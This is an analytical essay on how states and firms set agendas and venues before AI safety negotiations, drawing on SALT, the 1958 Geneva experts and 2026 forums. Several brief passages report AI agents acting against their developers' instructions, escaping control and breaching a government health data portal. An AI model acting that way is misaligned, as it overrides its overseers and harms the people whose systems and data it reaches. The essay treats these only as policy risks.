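# How States and Firms Set Agendas and Venues for Multilateral AI Safety Negotiations

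## What is settled before formal talks begin

Pre-negotiation is the stage of diplomacy in which governments decide whether to negotiate, where to meet, who will take part, what to discuss and how to reach decisions. The United States made several of these decisions alone as host of the G20 in 2026. The G20 consists of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. Its presidency passes to a different member each year and its members decide by consensus, according to SAIIA, a South African foreign-policy institute. Twelve days before the first preparatory meeting, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in *America Welcomes a New G20* (2025) that the United States would not invite South Africa, would invite Poland, and would limit the year's work to deregulation, energy supply chains and new technology. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that climate change, debt, development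 and inequality were off the agenda.

In September 2026, G20 ministers adopted the Carolina Principles, an American text on AI and other new technologies. China and Russia backed it, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (*Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ*, 2026). G20 leaders are due to adopt it formally when they meet in Miami on 14 December.

### Where pre-negotiation starts and ends

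Harold Saunders, who was responsible for Middle East policy at the US State Department during the Camp David talks of 1978, thought that theories of negotiation started too late. In a chapter of *International Negotiation Art and Science* (Bendahmane and McDonald, 1984), he described four stages in which the parties define the problem, commit to a negotiated settlement, arrange the negotiation, and negotiate. The first three stages are pre-negotiation, and in his experience they could take far more time and effort than the bargaining.

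As Saunders describes it, the commitment stage is the most demanding of the four. Each side has to judge that the present situation no longer serves it, that an acceptable settlement is available, that there is some chance of overcoming suspicion, and that the balance of forces allows a fair deal. According to Saunders, Egypt's president Anwar Sadat went to war in 1973 largely to change the last of these judgements. He could not match Israel's army, but a limited war could draw the United States and the Soviet Union into the diplomacy.

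I. William Zartman, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, defined pre-negotiation in 1989 as the period that begins when a party considers negotiation as an option and tells the others so (quoted in Pantev 2000, *Negotiating in the Balkans*). It ends when the parties agree to formal negotiations or when one of them drops the idea. In 1995, Raymond Cohen objected to definitions that cover the whole history of a relationship. He used the term only for contacts that prepare a negotiation the parties have already agreed to hold, so his period begins roughly where Zartman's ends.

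Zartman treats pre-negotiation as the opening phase of a negotiation. Janice Gross Stein disagreed, arguing in the 1989 volume *Getting to the Table* that it is a separate process that structures the later negotiation. From five case studies, she concluded that pre-negotiation generally set the boundaries of the talks and identified who would take part. In at least half the cases, it also fixed the agenda. Even when the parties had only a rough agenda, they had established what the talks would exclude, which by itself reduced uncertainty.

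Pantev found no proof that these differences of definition affect how diplomats work, but they do change what counts as preparation for talks on AI. If a scientific report convinces two governments that they face the same danger, pre-negotiation is already under way by Saunders's definition. By Zartman's, it begins when one of the governments proposes talks, and by Cohen's, when both have agreed to them. A working definition for AI has to include at least the decision to talk and the arrangements that follow, because governments are still making both.

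A more practical dispute is over how far the parties must agree on the problem before talks begin. Saunders warned that talks fail without some common definition of the problem. William Ury, a negotiation specialist at Harvard, replied in the same volume that Egypt and Israel made peace because they saw different problems. Egypt wanted sovereignty and Israel wanted security, so each could give the other what it most needed. Stein's cases give Ury some support, since the parties defined a problem early on but did not share a diagnosis. Saunders had also claimed less than Ury suggested. He asked only for enough common ground that both sides would be addressing the same issues. If that is right, two governments could negotiate over AI while one worries mainly about cyberattacks and the other about losing access to the technology, provided both accept that the talks will cover both subjects.

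### Five decisions that constrain one another

Governments have to decide whether to talk, where, with whom, on what agenda and under what rules. They seldom make these decisions in that order, and each one rules out some options for the others.

Of the choices made before formal talks begin, venue and participants are the most closely linked. Choosing the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, leaves China out. The G20 includes China, but it works by consensus, so any member can block a text. The United Nations includes all 193 member states and brings a much broader agenda. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, covered AI safety alongside human rights and the gap between countries that build AI and countries that lack it.

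A government can also start with the agenda and choose a venue to suit it. Suppose it wants limits on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI showing that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. Limits that left out either country would miss a large part of that computing power. The G7, which does not include China, is therefore the wrong place to conclude such an agreement, though its members could prepare a common position there. Once the talks include both the United States and China, the agenda has to be one that both will accept.

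A forum can also lose participants over its agenda. The United States boycotted the November 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, according to *Cumbre del G20 en Doral* in Diario Las Américas. Rubio's complaints about South Africa's presidency included its focus on climate change, diversity and aid, though they went well beyond the agenda.

A consensus rule limits what a host can do with the agenda it has chosen. The Carolina Principles passed by consensus, probably because a government can accept them and change very little. *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (MeriTalk) summarises them as saying that governments should rely on existing rules for each sector and keep new regulation for what those rules cannot handle. In the same week, China agreed to only part of a statement by G20 finance ministers, objecting to language on trade imbalances and debt (MLex, *G20 members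 agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade*, 2026). The host and the consensus rule were the same in both cases, but the finance statement directly affected Chinese interests.

A host can get round that obstacle by changing the kind of document it seeks. When G20 foreign ministers met at the end of October, nobody expected a negotiated declaration. The Canadian outlet Noovo Info reported in *Marco Rubio reçoit ses pairs du G20 en plein désordre mondial* (2026) that the United States planned to issue its own "conclusions" as president. Other members cannot block such a document, but the host cannot claim afterwards that they agreed to it.

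Some of these early choices last a long time. The SALT agreements, signed in 1972 and 1979, limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Fred Iklé, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the mid-1970s, said that their structure, categories and even outcome took shape under President Lyndon Johnson, who left office in January 1969, before the formal talks opened. This is one official's judgement, made in passing at the conference on which Bendahmane and McDonald's volume is based, but Iklé had been close to the negotiations.

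### What each kind of actor brings

Only a government can bind a state, and it must first reach agreement internally, which may be most of the work. Ellsworth Bunker, who negotiated for the United States over the Panama Canal, probably spent 95 percent of his effort on disagreements inside his own government, according to a chapter on teaching negotiation in Bendahmane and McDonald's volume. Settling those disagreements first makes talks with other states more efficient, but it leaves the negotiator little flexibility, because any concession may reopen the compromise at home.

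Governments depend on companies for access to frontier models and for much of the evidence about what those models can do. Tanner and colleagues report that an American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give officials up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The same month, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms to a working lunch with the G7 leaders. Companies also have commercial interests in the outcome of negotiations, and those interests differ. At the September G20 meeting, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, urged governments to regulate actual harm rather than hypothetical risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind raised the need for international standards and oversight, InfoCom reported.

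International bodies can convene states that no smaller group would invite, and collect views before anyone has to defend a position. The UN spent six months on consultations before its July dialogue and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first, while most other groups put safety first. Organisers can therefore tell in advance that an agenda devoted to safety alone may disappoint many of the governments whose votes they need. But these bodies can do only what their members authorise, and the UN dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session.

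Scientists supply facts so that neither side has to rely on the other's account. The chapter that mentions Bunker also raises disputes over Antarctic ecology and carbon dioxide, in which negotiators argue without knowing the physical facts and have to learn them together while protecting their interests. AI negotiators are in a similar position, made harder because private firms own much of the data. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from all the UN's regions, presented its first report in July 2026. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This may make the findings easier for rivals to accept, but it leaves the agenda entirely to governments.

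### Risks that give rivals a reason to talk

Rival states have the most reason to talk about dangers that neither can keep out alone. Cyberattacks are the clearest example. Someone in one country can use an AI model to find software weaknesses and attack a hospital or bank in another, and the victim's government has no authority over the attacker or the developer. Similarly, if a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, the outbreak will not stop at the border, so even a country with strict rules is at risk from the country with the laxest rules.

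Loss of control is a less familiar risk. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, may act against its developer's instructions and reach computers abroad. InfoCom reported that at the G20 meeting Henna Virkkunen, a European Commission vice-president, cited a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination. The UN panel found that the size of the software tasks agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Competition makes this risk harder to address domestically, because a government that slows its own developers for safety may fear that a rival will overtake it. A mutual commitment is one way to ease that fear.

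Other AI harms give rivals a weaker reason to negotiate. Tanner and colleagues note that the UN panel and the separate International AI Safety Report both cover job disruption alongside biosecurity. A state can do a good deal about employment with its own laws, whatever its rivals do. It might still value exchanging experience with them, but it does not need them to restrain themselves.

*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) puts none of these dangers at the centre. In its opening, the ministers present new technology as a source of prosperity and security as a quality that helps people adopt it. In Saunders's terms, the problem the G20 has agreed on is how to speed up innovation. A government that wants the same members to negotiate over shared dangers would have to go back to his first stage.

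### The main forums in December 2026

These are the principal places where several governments discuss AI together. Two-party channels such as the US-China AI dialogue are a separate matter.

- **G7:** leaders met in Évian, France, on 15–17 June 2026.
- **G20:** ministers adopted the Carolina Principles on 2 September 2026, and leaders meet in Miami on 14–15 December.
- **UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance:** all 193 member states had a seat in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and a second session follows in New York in May 2027.
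- **AI for Good Global Summit:** the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held it in Geneva on 7–10 July 2026.
- **AI summit series:** it began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and went on to Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi.
- **World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance:** China hosted both in Shanghai on 17–20 July 2026.
- **World AI Cooperation Organization:** 29 countries signed the agreement to found this China-backed body in July 2026.
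- **Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC):** leaders met in Shenzhen, China, in November 2026.
- **Pax Silica:** this US-led group on chip, AI and mineral supply chains held its second summit in Washington on 25–26 June 2026 and has 24 signatories.

### The view that power decides anyway

A sceptic can accept everything above and still argue that preparation matters little. On this view, strong states choose the venues, guests and subjects that suit them, and weaker states go along or stay away. These choices reflect power and interest, which would have led to much the same result through other arrangements.

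The G20's year under American leadership offers the sceptic good evidence. Two delegation members told the South China Morning Post that American officials had pressed to remove language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender from the draft leaders' declaration (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). One of them said the United States had favoured its own interests over those of smaller economies since the first meeting. Both spoke anonymously and had lost the argument, but their account fits the agenda Rubio had announced publicly. Saunders also gives the sceptic some support, since he made the balance of forces a condition for talks and his best example of someone changing that balance is a war.

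China's objection to the finance ministers' text proves that a host cannot dictate wording under a consensus rule, but it does not settle the matter. A sceptic could reply that China is strong enough to object anywhere, and that it had more at stake in trade than in a loose statement about innovation. Iklé's remark about SALT is harder to dismiss. If he was right, choices made under Johnson were still shaping an agreement that another president signed ten years later.

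Better evidence on whether preparation matters would come from cases where it changed while power and interests stayed roughly the same. For example, the same states might fail to agree in one forum but succeed in another, or a stalled negotiation might advance after its mandate was rewritten. Sceptics of preparation would have a stronger case if, whenever a major power was unwilling, carefully prepared talks collapsed as readily as poorly prepared ones.

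## Finding out whether the other side is ready to talk

According to Saunders, a government commits itself to negotiation only after judging that the other side may want a settlement too. It often cannot tell this from the outside. A public request embarrasses the government if the other side refuses, and even a yes can alarm allies and domestic opponents before anyone knows whether a deal is possible. So governments look for ways of asking that they can deny, or that do little harm if the answer is no.

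### Asking at low cost

In a private sounding, an official tells a counterpart what their government might accept without making a formal offer. American and Soviet negotiators prepared much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 this way. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's official history of the Johnson years, the agency's director, William Foster, and a Soviet negotiator named Roshchin drafted its main articles in late 1966, subject to approval by both governments. When Washington overruled Foster on a phrase he had tentatively accepted, the talks continued because he had not committed his government to it.

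The secrecy strained Washington's relations with West Germany. Washington had told its allies about the talks but had not consulted them on the wording of the draft. When they learned how much the superpowers had settled, the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, publicly made a personal attack on Foster. American officials then spent months persuading Bonn that the draft would not harm German interests.

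Unofficial talks involve scientists, former officials or company staff who cannot commit a government. They can suggest an idea and drop it without consequences. But somebody has to take the results to current officials, who can ignore them. A government learns from these talks what the other side's experts think, and only indirectly what that side's leaders would accept.

A government can also act first and watch the response. The other side learns more if the act involves giving something up, as suspending weapons tests does, than if it involves no sacrifice, like offering someone a place on the president's plane. In May 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined Donald Trump's flight to Beijing at the last minute. Some observers took this as a subtle signal to China, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Two days later,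 Trump said first that chip exports had not come up at the summit and then that they had, so Chinese officials cannot have learned much from the episode.

Experts from both sides can study a factual question together, such as whether each country could detect cheating by the other. In principle, this commits neither side to a treaty.

### Zartman's theory of ripeness

The best-known theory of when parties are ready to negotiate comes from Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*. He holds that a conflict is ripe for negotiation when the parties perceive both a mutually hurting stalemate and a way out. In a mutually hurting stalemate, neither side can escalate to victory and the deadlock hurts both, though perhaps unequally and for different reasons. Perceiving a way out requires each party to sense that they could find a solution and that the other side is willing to look for one, even if neither has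 a particular solution in mind.

Ripeness in this sense is necessary for serious negotiation but does not guarantee it, because someone still has to act on the opportunity. It also depends on perception. A hurting stalemate exists when leaders believe they are stuck, even on flimsy evidence, and a deadlock that is obvious to others does not count if the leaders cannot see it. A recent or approaching catastrophe helps but is not part of Zartman's definition. The pain may also lie mostly in the future, as in his example of South Africa between 1990 and 1994, where both sides negotiated because they saw a disaster coming.

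El Salvador's civil war is a clearer case. In November 1989, rebels fought their way into the main cities, including the capital, but failed to overthrow the government or start a popular uprising. Alvaro de Soto, the UN mediator, thought the rebels learned from the offensive that they could not win, and the country's elites learned that the army could not protect them.

Several scholars, including Roy Licklider, Barbara Walter and Marieke Kleiboer, have called the theory circular, arguing that an analyst recognises the ripe moment only because talks later succeeded. Zartman replies that researchers can look for ripeness without knowing the result, by checking whether leaders speak of pain and impasse, whether casualties and costs support what they say, and whether each side expects the other to return concessions. He claims to identify what has to be present for serious talks to start, but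 not to predict when a ripe moment will arrive.

This answers the logical objection fairly well, but it is less help to a diplomat who has to decide this week. US Secretary of State James Baker visited Belgrade in June 1991, as Yugoslavia was breaking up, and concluded that the parties did not yet feel enough urgency or danger for a serious dialogue. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the end of the Bosnian war, called that a crucial misreading. Zartman also concedes that the theory cannot predict when a party will stop pushing harder and start looking for an exit. Some never do, because pressure convinces them that their cause deserves more sacrifice. His example is Iran during the hostage negotiations with the United States, when it saw each new round of American pressure as justification for holding out.

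Later work, surveyed in a Routledge volume, adds the "mutually enticing opportunity" to the hurting stalemate as a reason to negotiate. Two states might talk because both expect to gain, even if the current situation isn't hurting either of them.

### Whether AI needs a crisis first

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), from the London institute Chatham House, makes an argument similar to Zartman's but based on different theory. It contends that rapid progress on governance may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. The United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that expose confidential models. Better summits will not change either fact, but a financial collapse, a misused autonomous weapon or a loss of control over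 an AI system might, because in a crisis leaders decide faster and opponents find it harder to block them.

The two leading AI powers do not seem to be in a stalemate in Zartman's sense. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". According to Fudan University's analysis, the gap is narrowing and China is building its own chips. If each government thinks it gains by carrying on, neither has much reason to accept limits, so Wilkinson and colleagues are probably right that a broad binding agreement cannot be reached for now.

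The historical evidence from Wilkinson and colleagues does not show that states need a crisis to reach agreement. They compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic because governments responded to them differently, but all three are crises, so the comparison cannot show how often states agree without one. The Outer Space Treaty is a counterexample. Johnson called for it in May 1966 and governments signed it in January 1967, during the Vietnam War but with no disaster in space. According to the Office of the Historian at the US State Department, the American ambassador in Moscow thought the Soviet Union wanted the treaty because it could not afford an arms race in space. The treaty mainly banned weapons that neither side had yet put in orbit, which was easier than limiting a technology that both sides are racing to build. Wilkinson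 and colleagues also allow that states can cooperate in narrow areas.

A crisis may also push rivals apart. If an AI-assisted attack shut down American hospitals and Washington blamed Beijing, sanctions and a faster AI race could follow. Wilkinson and colleagues warn about misattribution for this reason and admit that crises have not reliably produced good governance.

A smaller shock may be enough to start talks, if not to finish them. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials in both countries grew more worried. In May, their leaders agreed to resume official talks on AI. This sequence fits Zartman's view that an approaching or narrowly avoided disaster can have some of the same effect as a real one, though it does not prove that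 Mythos caused the talks to resume.

The Chatham House paper is most useful on what to prepare. A crisis causes pain but doesn't provide a way out, so Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft model agreements in advance, agree on "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and set up back-channels between officials and between experts. The paper also suggests that drafting could start while governments put off questions of enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty. That would make drafting easier, but rivals disagree most on those questions and would then have to settle them during the emergency, before attention moved elsewhere.

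### The road to SALT, 1966–1969

Preparing for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) took almost three years, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union were ready at different times. The United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964. The Soviet Union refused because it was behind and a freeze would have kept it there (Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). In 1966, the Soviet Union began building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow to shoot down incoming warheads, and President Johnson was under pressure to build one too. American officials feared that each side would keep adding missiles to get through the other's defences.

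In December 1966, Llewellyn Thompson, Johnson's adviser on the Soviet Union, proposed a freeze to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Moscow answered in January that it could consider defensive systems together with offensive missiles, and Washington formally accepted this nine days later. At the end of February the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to exchange views. Johnson announced this on 2 March without giving a date or place for talks.

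At that point the American government had no agreed position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, did not want to give up the option of missile defence or accept limits on improving American missiles. They also doubted that the United States could check Soviet compliance using only its own intelligence. On 14 March senior officials failed to settle these differences but decided to invite the Soviet Union to begin talks in Moscow on 12 April anyway. Thompson, by then ambassador in Moscow, delivered the invitation. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviet government did not reply.

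Johnson got a chance to ask in person that June, when Kosygin came to the United Nations after the Six-Day War. They met in Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara explained to a "bemused" Kosygin why missile defences were destabilising (National Security Archive, 2021). According to *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*, a record later compiled by senior State Department official Benjamin Read, Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension. He was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Johnson repeatedly asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives, but Kosygin said that the Middle East and Vietnam should come first.

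Kosygin was the right person for Johnson to approach, but the Soviet leadership was not yet ready to negotiate. Kieninger, citing Dobrynin's memoirs, says that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had not authorised Kosygin to bargain. Soviet leaders were also in the middle of a large missile build-up and wanted to reach parity first. The setting may have made things worse. A Soviet diplomat later said privately that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone instead of in front of so many people.

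In September 1967, McNamara announced a limited American missile defence, which he justified mainly by the threat from China. Johnson wrote to Kosygin again in January 1968 and got no immediate answer. By April his advisers disagreed about how to ask. Charles Bohlen, a Soviet specialist at the State Department, wanted to propose a ban on building more land-based missile launchers. Foster thought the Soviets would find that one-sided and preferred a letter setting out general aims. Johnson left the proposal out of his letter, which Dobrynin received on 3 May. Kosygin accepted talks in June, and Johnson announced them on 1 July, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. The more general letter may have helped, but the Soviet Union was also much closer to parity with the United States by then, and the two governments had just finished a treaty together.

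The agreement in principle finally forced Washington to settle its own position. At a meeting on 7 August, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told officials that their job was to work out how to reach an agreement safely, not to look for reasons they couldn't. A week later they approved a freeze on offensive missile launchers and equal limits on missile defences. On 19 August the Soviet leaders invited Johnson to Leningrad, and the next day Kosygin proposed that delegations start work in Geneva on 30 September. The White House planned to announce the summit on 21 August. On the night of 20 August, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson postponed the announcement.

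In September he had Thompson and his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, sound out Dobrynin again. They told very few people about the contacts. The Office of the Historian's list of documents, *Strategic Arms Control and the Abortive Summit July-December 1968*, includes a memorandum that existed in only two copies, with none at the State Department. By mid-November, Rostow thought that Moscow was ready for a summit. But Richard Nixon, who had just won the presidential election, let Moscow know that he objected. The White House dropped the idea in December.

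Nixon's officials then spent nine months on their own preparations, which the Office of the Historian documents in a later volume. According to *Nixon and Arms Control*, they saw the talks as part of a wider strategy towards Moscow. When SALT opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, Nixon wrote in his *Message to Ambassador Gerard C. Smith* (1969) that limiting strategic arms was a mutual interest.

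Both countries had kept building up their weapons during the delay. In late 1966, American officials expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles by mid-1968, against 1,054 American ones. The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,607. The United States developed the MIRV, a set of warheads that ride on one missile and strike separate targets. It first tested the MIRV on 16 August 1968, four days before the invasion. By the following June it had flown seven tests on its Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more.

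Each side could use satellites or radar to verify a ban on flight tests of missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). Once a missile had passed its tests, only inspectors on the ground could count its warheads, and the Soviet Union refused such inspections. When Senator Edward Brooke called for a pause in testing in April 1969, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that a pause would limit his options. SALT left MIRVs unrestricted, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own in 1974.

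It is unclear how much the invasion changed. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official at the time, believed that Johnson would have been willing to propose banning both MIRVs and missile defences. American instructions did leave room to consider a Soviet offer on MIRVs. But the same officials who prepared the August position had let the tests go ahead and left MIRVs out of their proposal, so Garthoff's view is plausible at best. The record better supports Iklé's remark that SALT took shape under Johnson. By August 1968, American officials had already decided to count launchers, to treat offensive and defensive weapons together and to check compliance mainly by their own means.

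### The Geneva experts of 1958

Ten years earlier, governments had tried to establish the facts first. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were considering a ban on nuclear tests but did not know whether they could detect violations. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to find out. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's article for the CIA, describes a single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada facing separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania, though in effect the Western scientists were dealing with the Soviet Union.

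The experts unanimously agreed on a report proposing a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships, with instruments to pick up sound, radio signals, seismic waves and fallout. According to the CIA article, posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could detect a one-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere by sampling fallout 5 to 20 days later, though with considerable error in its location. Aircraft could determine the time and place more accurately if someone already knew roughly where to look. Underground tests were harder because the instruments had to distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake.

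The technical work was tied to politics from the start. James Fisk, who led the American delegation, sat on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, which had told senior officials that April that halting tests after the current American series would be to the country's technical advantage. The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) that supervision was technically possible, and stressed that the Soviet experts agreed. He proposed negotiations and said that American tests would stop from 31 October. Until 1957 he had insisted that a test ban be part of a larger disarmament package, according to Time's *Who called the Geneva test-ban conference?* Robert Bacher, another of the American experts, became deputy head of the delegation to the political talks.

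New data then undermined the finding on underground tests. The experts had been able to study only one contained underground explosion. In October 1958, just before the suspension, the United States set off several more, and the data suggested that the network would struggle to identify small tests. The White House published this conclusion on 5 January 1959. Soviet negotiators at first refused to discuss the new data because their government had accepted the report as the basis for talks. The treaty that the three powers signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

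The conference was a useful test of whether the Soviet government was ready to talk. Soviet scientists accepted the principle of international control posts, and they could not have signed the report without their government's permission. But governments treated a provisional finding as settled, so when the science changed, the correction looked like an American retreat. An agreed procedure for revising the report might have made the correction less suspicious. Evidence about AI changes much faster than seismology did, so a joint technical study of frontier models would need such a procedure even more.

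### What scientists have prepared for AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the nearest AI counterpart to the scientists' meetings of the Cold War. This unofficial series began in Britain in October 2023 and has since met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. It brings together senior Western and Chinese researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed several red lines. For example, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and none should help people build weapons of mass destruction. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere held quieter meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023.

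There is little evidence that governments have acted on such unofficial talks. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Unofficial US-China dialogues had discussed military AI for several years before that, but both governments had their own reasons to agree, and the shared subject is weak evidence that the dialogues led to the agreement.

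Even the best-known precedent for unofficial talks is hard to judge. In 1964, two American scientists argued against missile defences at a meeting of the Pugwash conferences, an unofficial series on nuclear dangers. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument at the 1967 Glassboro summit, but his government signed a treaty limiting such defences in 1972. The scientists may have helped to change Soviet minds, but so may the cost of missile defences and the prospect of an American system.

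Two official bodies now assess the evidence on AI. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and representatives named by some 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD advise on it. It published its first full edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The UN's scientific panel has a wider remit, and its first report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and the economy. Its next report is meant to inform the second UN dialogue in 2027. The panel has a three-year mandate, which is longer than the dialogue's.

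So far, both bodies seem to have influenced what governments discuss more than what they do. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private meeting in July 2026 at which participants saw different forums converging on the same risks, partly because of the two reports. Several thought the UN panel had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. These are the impressions of people who follow the subject closely. At the UN dialogue in Geneva, the EU called for a credible and independent scientific baseline, while the American delegate spoke mainly about adoption and growth. Neither statement suggests that the report had changed a government's position. The two bodies are also not fully independent of each other, since Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other.

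Critics also dispute whether the UN panel is independent of outside interests. On 8 July, just after the Geneva session, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that its preliminary report had not established this. The panel refuses to recommend policies, which protects it from one kind of pressure but doesn't show a doubtful government how it chose its evidence or handled its members' ties to companies and states. Washington objects to the panel for a different reason. In February 2026 it voted against the appointment of the members, arguing that the UN was exceeding its role. Fuller disclosure might satisfy those who doubt the panel's independence, but it would do little to address Washington's objection.

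The 1958 experts came as national delegations, so each government could learn something about the other's position from their agreement. Members of the AI bodies speak for themselves, which makes it easier for them to revise a finding, but a Chinese scientist's signature is little evidence of what Beijing would accept.

### Serious soundings and delay

Governments sometimes negotiate to rest, rearm or relieve outside pressure. Zartman thinks this is hard to spot at the outset, partly because leaders may not yet be clear about their own motives. Their actions between meetings are usually better evidence than their statements during them.

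A proposal that names a date and place is one good sign that a government is ready to talk. Kosygin's statement in February 1967 that he was willing to exchange views brought no progress for over a year, whereas his proposal of August 1968 named Geneva and 30 September. Another good sign is that a government accepts a condition it might have resisted, as Washington did when it agreed to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, or confronts its own objectors. Rusk's meeting of 7 August would have been a strong signal to Moscow if Moscow could have seen it.

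A government that is stalling tends to agree to talks in principle and then go silent, or to set new conditions unrelated to the subject, but it may still mean to negotiate later. The Soviet Union did both in 1967 while it built missiles. It demanded that Vietnam be dealt with first, partly because it was competing with China for the loyalty of other communist parties and could not easily be seen dealing with Washington. It agreed to talks in 1968 with the war still going on, though by then the Americans and North Vietnamese had begun to negotiate.

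Similar doubts apply to AI. The United States and China held one official meeting on AI in May 2024, and the planned second round never took place. Fudan University proposes chip exports as the most practical and easily checked test of whether both sides are sincere about renewed talks. Exports are easy to check, but they depend on more than sincerity about talks. Washington could sincerely want an agreement to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and still refuse to sell China advanced chips.

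Attendance is even weaker evidence that a government is ready to talk. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, told an audience in July 2026 that talks let the United States see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, Chow reported. A government with that aim would come well prepared whether or not it wanted an agreement. Asking for something small by a fixed date, such as the name of an official to call about an AI incident, reveals more. A government that is stalling might also agree, but one that refuses is probably not ready for anything larger.

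## Two-party talks or a wider group

A government that thinks its rival may be ready to talk still has to decide how many others to include. Governments tried several formats in one week of September 2026. On 21 September, 22 leaders, none from the United States or China, published an appeal for controls on frontier models. On 23 September, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI, and Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington, where he and Donald Trump agreed on an AI dialogue between only their two governments.

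### Two states, a willing group or everyone

The United States and China have good reasons to start with two-party talks. Their companies build the most capable models, so a rule they both accept would cover most of the technology at once. Two delegations can also keep talks secret, so an official who has to admit that an AI agent escaped its developer's control will probably say more to one counterpart than to delegates from 193 countries. And each government has to satisfy only one foreign partner, along with its opponents at home.

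The drawback of two-party talks is that other states haven't agreed to anything. They may suspect a bargain at their expense, and some can weaken it, for instance by renting computing power to firms that want to avoid the rules. They also have interests that neither leader will look after. According to VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals. A channel for AI incidents between Washington and Beijing would have excluded Australia. Two-party talks are also fragile, since either side can end them by not turning up.

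Middle powers, which have diplomatic weight but lack the leading developers, can agree quickly if they invite only governments that already want the same thing. They also have a better claim than two superpowers to speak for the rest of the world. But companies outside their borders build most frontier models, so a middle-power agreement is the most vulnerable to being ignored by outsiders. Secrecy helps these governments little because their influence depends mainly on publicity.

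Starting with all states leaves no outsiders, at least formally, so no government can complain later that others wrote the rules without it. But the negotiations take longer. Confidential discussion is nearly impossible in a group that large, and under a consensus rule a state with little interest in frontier AI can hold out for something else it wants. If the members vote instead, the losers can ignore the result.

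### A worked example

Suppose a text takes effect only if every state in the group accepts it, and each state independently accepts with probability 0.98. The chance that all *n* states accept is then 0.98ⁿ. The UN panel's figures for the 500 largest AI supercomputers give a rough measure of what each group would cover.

| Starting group | Share of computing power | Chance that all accept |
|---|---|---|
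| United States and China | about 90% | 0.96 |
| 20 states without either of them | at most about 10% | 0.67 |
| All 193 UN members | close to 100% | 0.02 |

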